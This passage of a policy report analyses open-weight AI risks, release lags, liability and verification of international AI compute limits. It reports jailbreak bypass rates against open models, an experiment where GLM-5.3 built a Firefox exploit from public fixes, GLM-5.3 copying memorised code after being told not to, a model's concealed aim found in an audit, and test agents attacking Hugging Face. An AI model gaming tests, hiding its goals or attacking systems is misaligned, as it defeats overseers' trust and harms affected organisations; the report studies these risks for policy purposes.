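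Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. CAISI independently judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model to date. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that, in tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

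Poor safeguards are partly the developer's choice. In 2025 CAISI used publicly known tricks to try to make models answer harmful requests. DeepSeek's open models complied in 95% to 100% of tests and the American models in 5% to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. The American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so careful training can probably make an open model resist simple tricks, although it offers much less protection against someone who retrains the model.

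It is harder to show what attackers have done than to test in a laboratory what they could do. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argued this autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people call Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous. He now expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works.

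Finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. But criminals need time to build tools around a new model, so a few quiet weeks after an open release are weak evidence about its effects, and nobody can reverse the release. The October disclosures are ambiguous because defenders looking for flaws to fix also produce disclosures. A rise in disclosures therefore does not show how much harm open models have caused.

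### Evidence on biological weapons

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But access to AI models did not clearly help novices do laboratory work in a randomised trial in mid-2025. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices tasks that together resembled the production of a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others had just the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

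OpenAI tested the marginal risk of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models.

Both results are reassuring about the models of 2025, but open models have improved a great deal since. Özcan and colleagues compare two other expert reports, from the US National Academies and RAND, which both concluded that making a biological weapon with AI's help still took substantial expertise. RAND, however, saw general-purpose models rapidly approaching expert level. The case against open release is therefore less well supported for biology than for hacking. But the possible harm is worse and harder to repair, because vaccinating a population takes longer than fixing software,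 which a company can do in days.

### How far open models lag

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, evaluators find the earlier closed model that an open model matches and compare the two release dates. AISI ran 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and reverse engineering, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months.

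Other evaluators report similar figures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability on a par with that of a closed model OpenAI released in December 2025. For GLM-5.3, CAISI estimates a cyber lag of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, gives a longer estimate.

| Evaluator | Open models | Ability | Lag in months |
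|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models up to 2024 | Various tasks | 5–22 |
| AISI | January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| AISI, from outside data | Models up to late 2025 | General | 4–8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber | About 4 |
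| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ, so a difference of a month or two between rows may only reflect different tests. The gap has narrowed since 2024 but remains. It understates how far ahead the companies with closed models are, because they can use a model internally before they release it.

### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. If open models are four to seven months behind, the first one would complete it between August and November 2026.

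Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open model, did it slightly sooner. Moonshot released it on 16 July, three months after Mythos Preview, and it completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights.

Kimi K3's one success doesn't make the two models equal. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, and the two most reliable ones completed the range in six and seven of their ten attempts. With one success in ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. It also did not take full control of the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. GLM-5.3 is a better match because it nearly equalled Mythos Preview's exploit count a few weeks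 later, and its August release falls inside the predicted window.

Even an unreliable attacker can be dangerous if attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A real network would be harder to attack, because failed attempts might alert its defenders. The range has no defenders, and its builders planted a route through it.

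Closed models have meanwhile improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the same lag holds, an open model with this ability would arrive between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

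### What defenders can do in a few months

The lag is useful only if defenders get the closed model first and act on what it finds. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Someone then has to write a fix for each flaw, and users have to install it. An organisation that updates its systems every three months could spend most of a four-month lag waiting for its next update.

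Published security fixes can help attackers. Mozilla publishes the corrected code for its Firefox browser before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from this code to the flaws. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built a web page that could read files on the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian account of the experiment, adds that the attack worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October and took 12 to 48 hours to develop. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending. Epoch AI advises software makers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and to avoid publishing fixes at the same time for flaws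 that an attacker could combine.

A company that cannot find and fix every flaw can still watch its network and limit how far an intruder gets. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody responding to alarms, and a mistake in its router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove a model could evade a capable security team, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The centre still wants organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

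Restricted access also leaves out many defenders. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers need advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Hugging Face's use of open models against OpenAI's agents supports this argument. But equal access may still favour attackers until defenders have repaired their many systems, because an attacker needs only one way in.

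### Outside scrutiny

Supporters of open release say that outsiders make models safer by examining them. The evidence for this is good but limited. AISI has a team whose research requires access to weights. CAISI tested its own copies of DeepSeek's models to be sure that it wasn't testing a filter added by the company. It found that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government positions in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 copied code from memory after being told not to (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

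A full audit requires more than the weights. In the 2025 auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues, the teams that found the model's concealed aim also had the training data, which developers seldom publish. Outsiders also concentrate on a few models. About 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. Scrutiny that starts on the day of release is also too late to prevent the release. A developer could get much of the benefit without an irreversible release by giving independent auditors the weights and the data beforehand, but the public would then have to trust the developer's choice of auditors.

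### Independence from foreign suppliers

In June 2026 the United States government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, then widely regarded as the world's most advanced model, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that the suspension made developers and businesses worry about relying on American AI. A hospital or ministry that had downloaded an open model would still have had it. France supports the open-weight company Mistral partly for this reason.

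Open weights protect a country well against a sudden cut-off, but leave it dependent on the foreign developer for newer models. If the developer stops publishing, the country's copy keeps working but falls behind, and most countries could not train a replacement. They may also inherit the developer's political slant, as the DeepSeek tests showed, although users with the weights can look for it and try to remove it.

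### A counterweight to monopoly

Open weights are the most direct way to give outsiders AI comparable to a national project's or a dominant company's, because no official can revoke them. A newspaper could use an open model to analyse a government's records. A coup would also be harder if open models were nearly as capable as the project's.

A lag of four to seven months between leading and open models seems tolerable at today's pace, but it would matter far more if AI took over AI research. If a leading project advanced ten times as fast as today, six months of its work would equal five years at the current pace, and open developers might not be able to keep up. They would also have nothing to publish if the government had merged or barred all the companies that train large models.

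The number of chips people have also limits what they can do with an open model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Stored at one byte each, they fill the memory of four H100 chips, and the model needs more memory to run, so suppose each copy takes eight chips. A university with 80 chips could run 10 copies, while OpenAI, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, could run more than 200,000. With the same model, OpenAI could put thousands of times as many agents to work on research, persuasion or hacking. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the security executive Pukar Hamal makes a similar point about countries, saying that American companies have the most chips and data.

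Users can rent chips, but a few American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, and a government could order them to refuse a customer. Open release is therefore a weak check on what the owners of large data centres can do. It is a better check on their ability to stop others from using AI at all, because one good copy of a model is enough for many purposes. For example, a lawyer with one copy can still search a million documents, though slowly.

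The supply of open models also depends on the companies that train them. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta released its models openly to get more people using them, which would improve them. A company with that motive may stop releasing its models openly when it can earn more from a closed one. The strongest open models now come from Chinese companies, and the Chinese government could tell them to stop releasing them.

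### Who answers for harm after release

Responsibility becomes hard to assign because several parties contribute to the harm. A developer trains the model, someone else removes its safeguards and republishes it, a website hosts the altered copy, and a criminal uses it. The criminal is liable but may be impossible to find, particularly if the model ran on private machines and left no records with any company.

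Licences do little to control how people use released models. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese developers used Meta's models for military purposes despite a licence that prohibited it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use and disclaims the developer's liability. The disclaimer applies to people who accept the licence, so it would not necessarily block a claim by someone else whose systems a criminal had attacked using the model.

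In the United States, such a victim would probably have to show that the developer was negligent. Courts are often reluctant to blame one party for another's deliberate crime unless the crime was foreseeable. A developer whose own tests had shown that its model could build attacks would find it hard to argue that the crime was unforeseeable. Liability could therefore discourage testing, because a company that never tested its model would have less to explain in court, so it works better alongside a legal duty to test.

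The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defects even if they were not careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to a paid service may well be acting commercially, but courts will have to decide. The directive compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it.

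Someone who strips a general-purpose model's safeguards does not take on a developer's duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, those duties apply only if a modification uses more than about a third of the compute that trained the original model, and removing safeguards takes far less.

A court can make the original developer pay damages but cannot get the released weights back. Accountability for open release therefore has to apply mostly before publication.

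### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose basing a model's openness on evidence of its safety. Most models would remain free to download. A model that crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose identity and security the provider had checked, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. The most dangerous models might not qualify for any open tier, and Özcan and colleagues accept that this could leave most of the world without access to them.

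AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods with help from specialists in fields like biosecurity. A developer could present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a release is safe. This would address an inconsistency seen in 2025, when Anthropic applied strict safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make biological and other weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. A threshold is of little use if one company follows it and another publishes an equally dangerous model.

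Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 had some features of tiered access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It then published them for everyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. The two-week delay gave defenders a little warning, but in a real tiered system, publication would have depended on the test results.

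Better safeguards could allow more models into the open tier. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, though it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because attackers use the same skills as ordinary programmers. Özcan and colleagues describe other methods, such as encrypting parts of a model or training it to resist tampering, as promising but immature.

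A model at any tier below full openness can be stolen, just as a closed model can. If one approved researcher leaks the weights, the model becomes permanently open. Sandboxes reduce this risk, but they rule out some research and let the provider cut users off.

### Policy in the United States, Europe and China

The EU has the most demanding law. Its AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Because developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, the Code emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand. The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer their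 models in the EU, although a European regulator would struggle to remove a file that people have already copied around the world.

American policy favours open release and places few requirements on it. A 2024 Commerce Department report recommended monitoring open models for danger but found too little evidence to restrict them. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models and told CAISI to evaluate Chinese ones. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for companies to monitor their models, which they can do before publication, but they cannot monitor copies running on other people's computers. The government has also restricted foreigners' access to a leading closed model, as the Fable 5 suspension showed. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues had suggested that the United States might combine these approaches by promoting open models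 up to some level of ability and protecting the most advanced models as national assets.

China's Interim Measures apply to both open and closed models, but do not require tests for unexpected dangerous abilities before a company publishes weights. Z.ai presented its delay as its own safety decision. Chinese companies have gained many foreign users through open release, which gives Beijing a reason to allow it. However, Özcan and colleagues note doubts about whether Beijing will keep doing so if it comes to see the best models as strategic assets.

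## How an international limit on AI would be checked and enforced

No country's AI laws fully bind developers abroad. A government that wants to limit what foreign developers do can restrict their access to chips or threaten their data centres, but it can also offer to accept the same limit itself. The two sides would then have to agree on what to limit, who inspects, what counts as a breach and what happens after one.

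### What the parties would limit

An agreement could limit the compute used in training, the abilities of the finished models or the ways people use them. Limiting abilities would address the danger most directly, but Belfield points out that governments often discover them only after training or even after release. Uses are hard to see from outside, since the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. Compute is a crude guide to danger, but a developer knows the amount before training starts, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. Belfield therefore ties his rules to compute. In 2024 the usual threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ FLOP, five times his figure for GPT-4.

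Belfield would license large training runs rather than stop them. Companies would notify their own government before a run above a set threshold. In later years they would also have to submit a safety case and perhaps wait for approval. Belfield's International AI Agency would make these national systems consistent and check that governments enforce them. It would start with joint tests of frontier models, then add common safeguards, monitoring, and eventually trial inspections of data centres. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would also promote research and share the benefits.

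Within a country, the regulator would halt any run that broke the rules and could punish the laboratory and the data centre according to how much each was at fault. Between countries, the penalty would come from Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with a certified regime could import advanced chips. This would work well against a country that depends on imports, but less well against the two countries that matter most: the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and China, which is building its own industry but is still far behind. A country could also import what it needed while certified and break the rules afterwards, because chips last for years.

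In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, propose stopping the most advanced AI work altogether. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People would keep today's safe applications, and the halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

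Under Belfield's system, a company breaches the rules if it trains a large model without notice or approval. Under a halt, any training run above the limit is a breach, however careful the company is, so inspectors have less to judge. Banned research is harder to define, because a paper on running chatbots more cheaply may also show how to train a dangerous model with fewer chips.

### Following the chips

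Verification is easiest to start at the factories that make AI chips. Belfield counts only one to three companies worldwide at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that nuclear suppliers control. For example, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips. Inspectors at a few plants could count most of the world's new AI chips as they leave.

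Each chip would then have a unique number in an international registry, and its owners would report every sale. Auditors would visit a random sample of chips to check that they were at their registered locations. The sample could be small. If a country has a million registered chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them, an audit of 500 chips has a 99% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). An owner might claim that the missing chips had broken, so the rules should require owners to hand over broken chips.

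No international registry of AI chips exists, and random audits of one could not find chips that were never registered. Manufacturers have sales records and governments have export licences, but the number of smuggled chips remains uncertain. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest.

A register of owners also misses people who rent chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The rented chips could all be at their registered locations, so verification has to cover who uses a chip as well as who owns it.

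### Inspecting data centres

Inside a data centre, inspectors would compare the chips with the registry, look for tampering and check the operator's reports of how it uses them. Belfield describes a proposal for doing part of this remotely. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects company secrets. But an operator training a model could claim that its chips were serving customers, so inspectors would also need trustworthy records of what the chips computed.

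No international body inspects AI data centres today. The nearest equivalents are voluntary checks, such as METR's visit to OpenAI and the tests that AISI and CAISI run on new models. These cover models and company records, but not the number of chips.

Commercial satellite images are already good enough to find the largest sites, because a big data centre needs a substation, cooling equipment and a lot of land. They are much less useful for finding small sites. Ten thousand H100s consume about 7 megawatts, or perhaps twice that with servers and cooling, which is no more than many factories use. They would fit in a warehouse or inside an existing data centre. Electricity records could reveal unusual demand, but only if the government shared them honestly.

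Engineers could build some of the checks into the chips. A protected part of each chip would hold a secret key and use it to sign messages. A server at a known place could send the chip a message and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the key is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Nvidia announced optional software for locating its chips in December 2025, but most chips in use were not designed for verification by a distrustful foreign power. Someone with a good laboratory might extract the key. The check also would not show what the chip is being used for.

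Whistleblowers can expose violations that monitoring instruments miss. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz before international inspectors had been there. A secret training run needs engineers, electricians and managers. If each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 63%. With 20 people the chance is 18%, so AI that does the engineers' work would make the secret easier to keep. Since January 2026 California has protected some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. But an American or Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret government project could go to prison.

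### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a state agrees not to train any model with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but secretly keeps 10,000 H100s. That stockpile is about 1.5% of Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China and about an eighth of the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia.

In training, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the cluster does 4 × 10¹⁸ and would need 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 290 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. If the chips never entered the registry, random audits would miss them, and the site might look like an ordinary factory from above. Foreign intelligence services and whistleblowers would have about nine months to find it.

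Inspectors would have less time each year to detect a prohibited training project. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, a project that starts a year later can reach the same capability in a third of the time, or 96 days.

| Years after the agreement | FLOP needed for the same capability | Days on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
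| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 290 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 370 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.2 | 41 |

After the first year, the state would no longer have to hide its training run. A run of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model as capable as the one the parties meant to prevent, and a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow it. To keep that capability out of reach, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. By the fifth year, inspectors would be looking for 41 chips, about as many as a university department might own.

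Belfield expects his threshold to rise, so that it covers only a few frontier systems and spares everyone else the paperwork. This makes sense for examining the most powerful models before anyone uses them, but the threshold would have to fall to keep a particular dangerous ability from everybody.

This is the best argument for the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose. If the ban slowed efficiency gains from a factor of three a year to a factor of 1.5, a violator would still need about 1,300 chips after five years. But inspectors would have to supervise what scientists study, and a new idea is much easier to hide than a chip.

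The danger from a hidden model also depends on what everyone else is allowed to build. Under licensing, other developers would probably have stronger models that defenders could use, but under a halt the hidden model might become the strongest in the world. Cheating would bring a bigger advantage under a halt, so a halt needs better inspection than licensing does.

A state might also evade the limit by training a model almost up to the threshold, stopping, and later continuing from the saved weights as though this were a new project. The parties can prevent this by counting all the compute that has ever gone into a model. A training run spread across many small sites is harder to deal with. Belfield concedes that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if distributed training or algorithms improved significantly.

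### Nuclear precedents

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all the dangerous activities, starting with uranium mines. Its inspectors would have wide access, and no country could use its Security Council veto to block its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

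The order of steps could divide the United States and China in the same way. A freeze would preserve an American lead in compute of about seven to one, so China would want chips before it admitted inspectors. The United States would want the opposite order. Conditions are more favourable than in 1946 in one respect, which is that even the leader has something to gain from restraint, because an AI system, unlike a bomb, might escape from its owner.

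The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a more encouraging precedent. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted IAEA inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. In 1963, John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. The treaty is not the only reason, because American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also discouraged many governments.

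Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Many states have since given the agency wider access, including to sites they have not declared. A state can also leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and carried out its first nuclear test three years later. Three months is about as long as the hidden cluster needs after one year of better algorithms, so an AI agreement would need a much longer notice period, or a rule that a state must surrender its imported chips when it leaves.

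Punishing a breach can also end the inspections. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

Nuclear material is easier to police than computation. The IAEA knows that a bomb requires roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of uranium-235, and this amount is stable, while the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. The agency aims to detect a diversion of bomb-ready material within a month. Inspectors who met the same deadline would catch the hidden cluster in its first two years but not in its third.

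### The "dead zone" and the AI cartel

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection. In their chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear weapons depend on visible facilities with few other uses, but military and civilian AI are often the same system. To tell military from civilian use, an inspector would have to see both military and economic secrets. A government might therefore refuse inspection even if it meant to comply.

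Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead of a universal treaty. Its members would adopt standards that make military AI recognisable, such as watermarks that others can verify, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments might pay more for systems that met the standards and help cover compliance costs, while companies that refused could lose access to lucrative markets.

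Vaynman and Volpe's objection is very strong against a limit on how AI is used. It is weaker against a limit on training compute, because an inspector who only needs to know the size of a training run doesn't have to find out whether its purpose is military or commercial. But this advantage shrinks as the threshold falls. Once 41 chips are enough to reach the threshold, inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses and universities, and Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse that kind of intrusion.

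The cartel also has weaknesses. Labeling military systems does not address accidents in civilian ones, such as when agents from a company's tests attacked Hugging Face. A government could also secretly do military work on hardware it had declared civilian. The companies that wrote the standards could use them to shut out competitors, so someone outside the cartel would have to approve the standards.

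In the same collection, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. If she is right, an agreement that only slowed development would prolong the danger. Good inspections would shorten the period of uncertainty even if AGI took longer to arrive, so her argument is mainly a case against a pause that nobody can verify. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the speed of the race is itself dangerous and wants baseline standards backed by verification and incentives.

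### States outside the bargain

A limit that the United States and China negotiated would bind or affect people in about 190 other countries. Those countries would gain some protection from an AI disaster that they could not prevent themselves. Most have no frontier developer, so they would give up little at first. But a limit could make the current ranking of countries in AI permanent, and the two leading states might keep using their existing models for military or commercial advantage.

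Governments without nuclear weapons have made this complaint for decades, because the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament and still have their weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear powers has joined it. India, which calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory, never signed it and developed nuclear weapons.

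Under Belfield's proposal, other countries would get access to chips and research, and a share of the benefits. These are real incentives, but a state that joins because it would otherwise get no chips has not freely consented. Countries with money and engineers, such as France, Japan or the United Arab Emirates, could also host a large training run if they stayed outside the agreement. They would have more reason to accept a limit if they had votes on the agency's board, a say in changing the threshold, or a part in an AI system that states built jointly.

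An agency like the IAEA would answer to its member governments. The IAEA's inspectors report through its director general to a board of 35 states, which can refer a breach to the Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto there, so either could block its own punishment. Baruch wanted to abolish this use of the veto. In practice, if either country broke the limit, the main penalty would be that the other stopped complying too.

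Inspectors can also abuse their position. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover with the UN teams searching for Iraq's weapons. An AI inspector might see methods worth billions of dollars, so a government could reasonably fear espionage. Mixed teams and limits on what inspectors may copy would help. An independent panel could hear complaints from companies and governments. Ordinary citizens would still have little influence unless their parliaments could question the officials on the board.

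### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' argument that the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it may also make Beijing careful about what it reveals.

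The first exchange took place in New York in September, as part of trade negotiations. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

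An incident channel is meant to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, for instance if American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. It does not limit what anyone may build. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force was still considering a reporting requirement for companies in October.

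The details were still vague in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent spoke of exchanging "best practices" for testing models before release. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described a more demanding agenda that included a common definition of major risks, deadlines for reporting a loss of control, and consequences for failing to report. Those consequences would bring the channel closer to an enforceable agreement.

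After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This understanding covers much more than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which was about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

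This is a limit on use, which is the hardest kind to verify. An inspector would have to know how an army makes its decisions, and a commander who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is only formally involved. The understanding may still be useful, because officers on both sides can cite it when they design their procedures.

Trump ruled out anything broader for now, telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi asked for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

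The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By the end of the month, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a modest step towards Belfield's common national rules.

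### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

The UN gives more countries a say but has no power to limit AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect data centres. But the panel could help governments agree on facts that a treaty would need, such as how quickly algorithms are improving and when a threshold is out of date.

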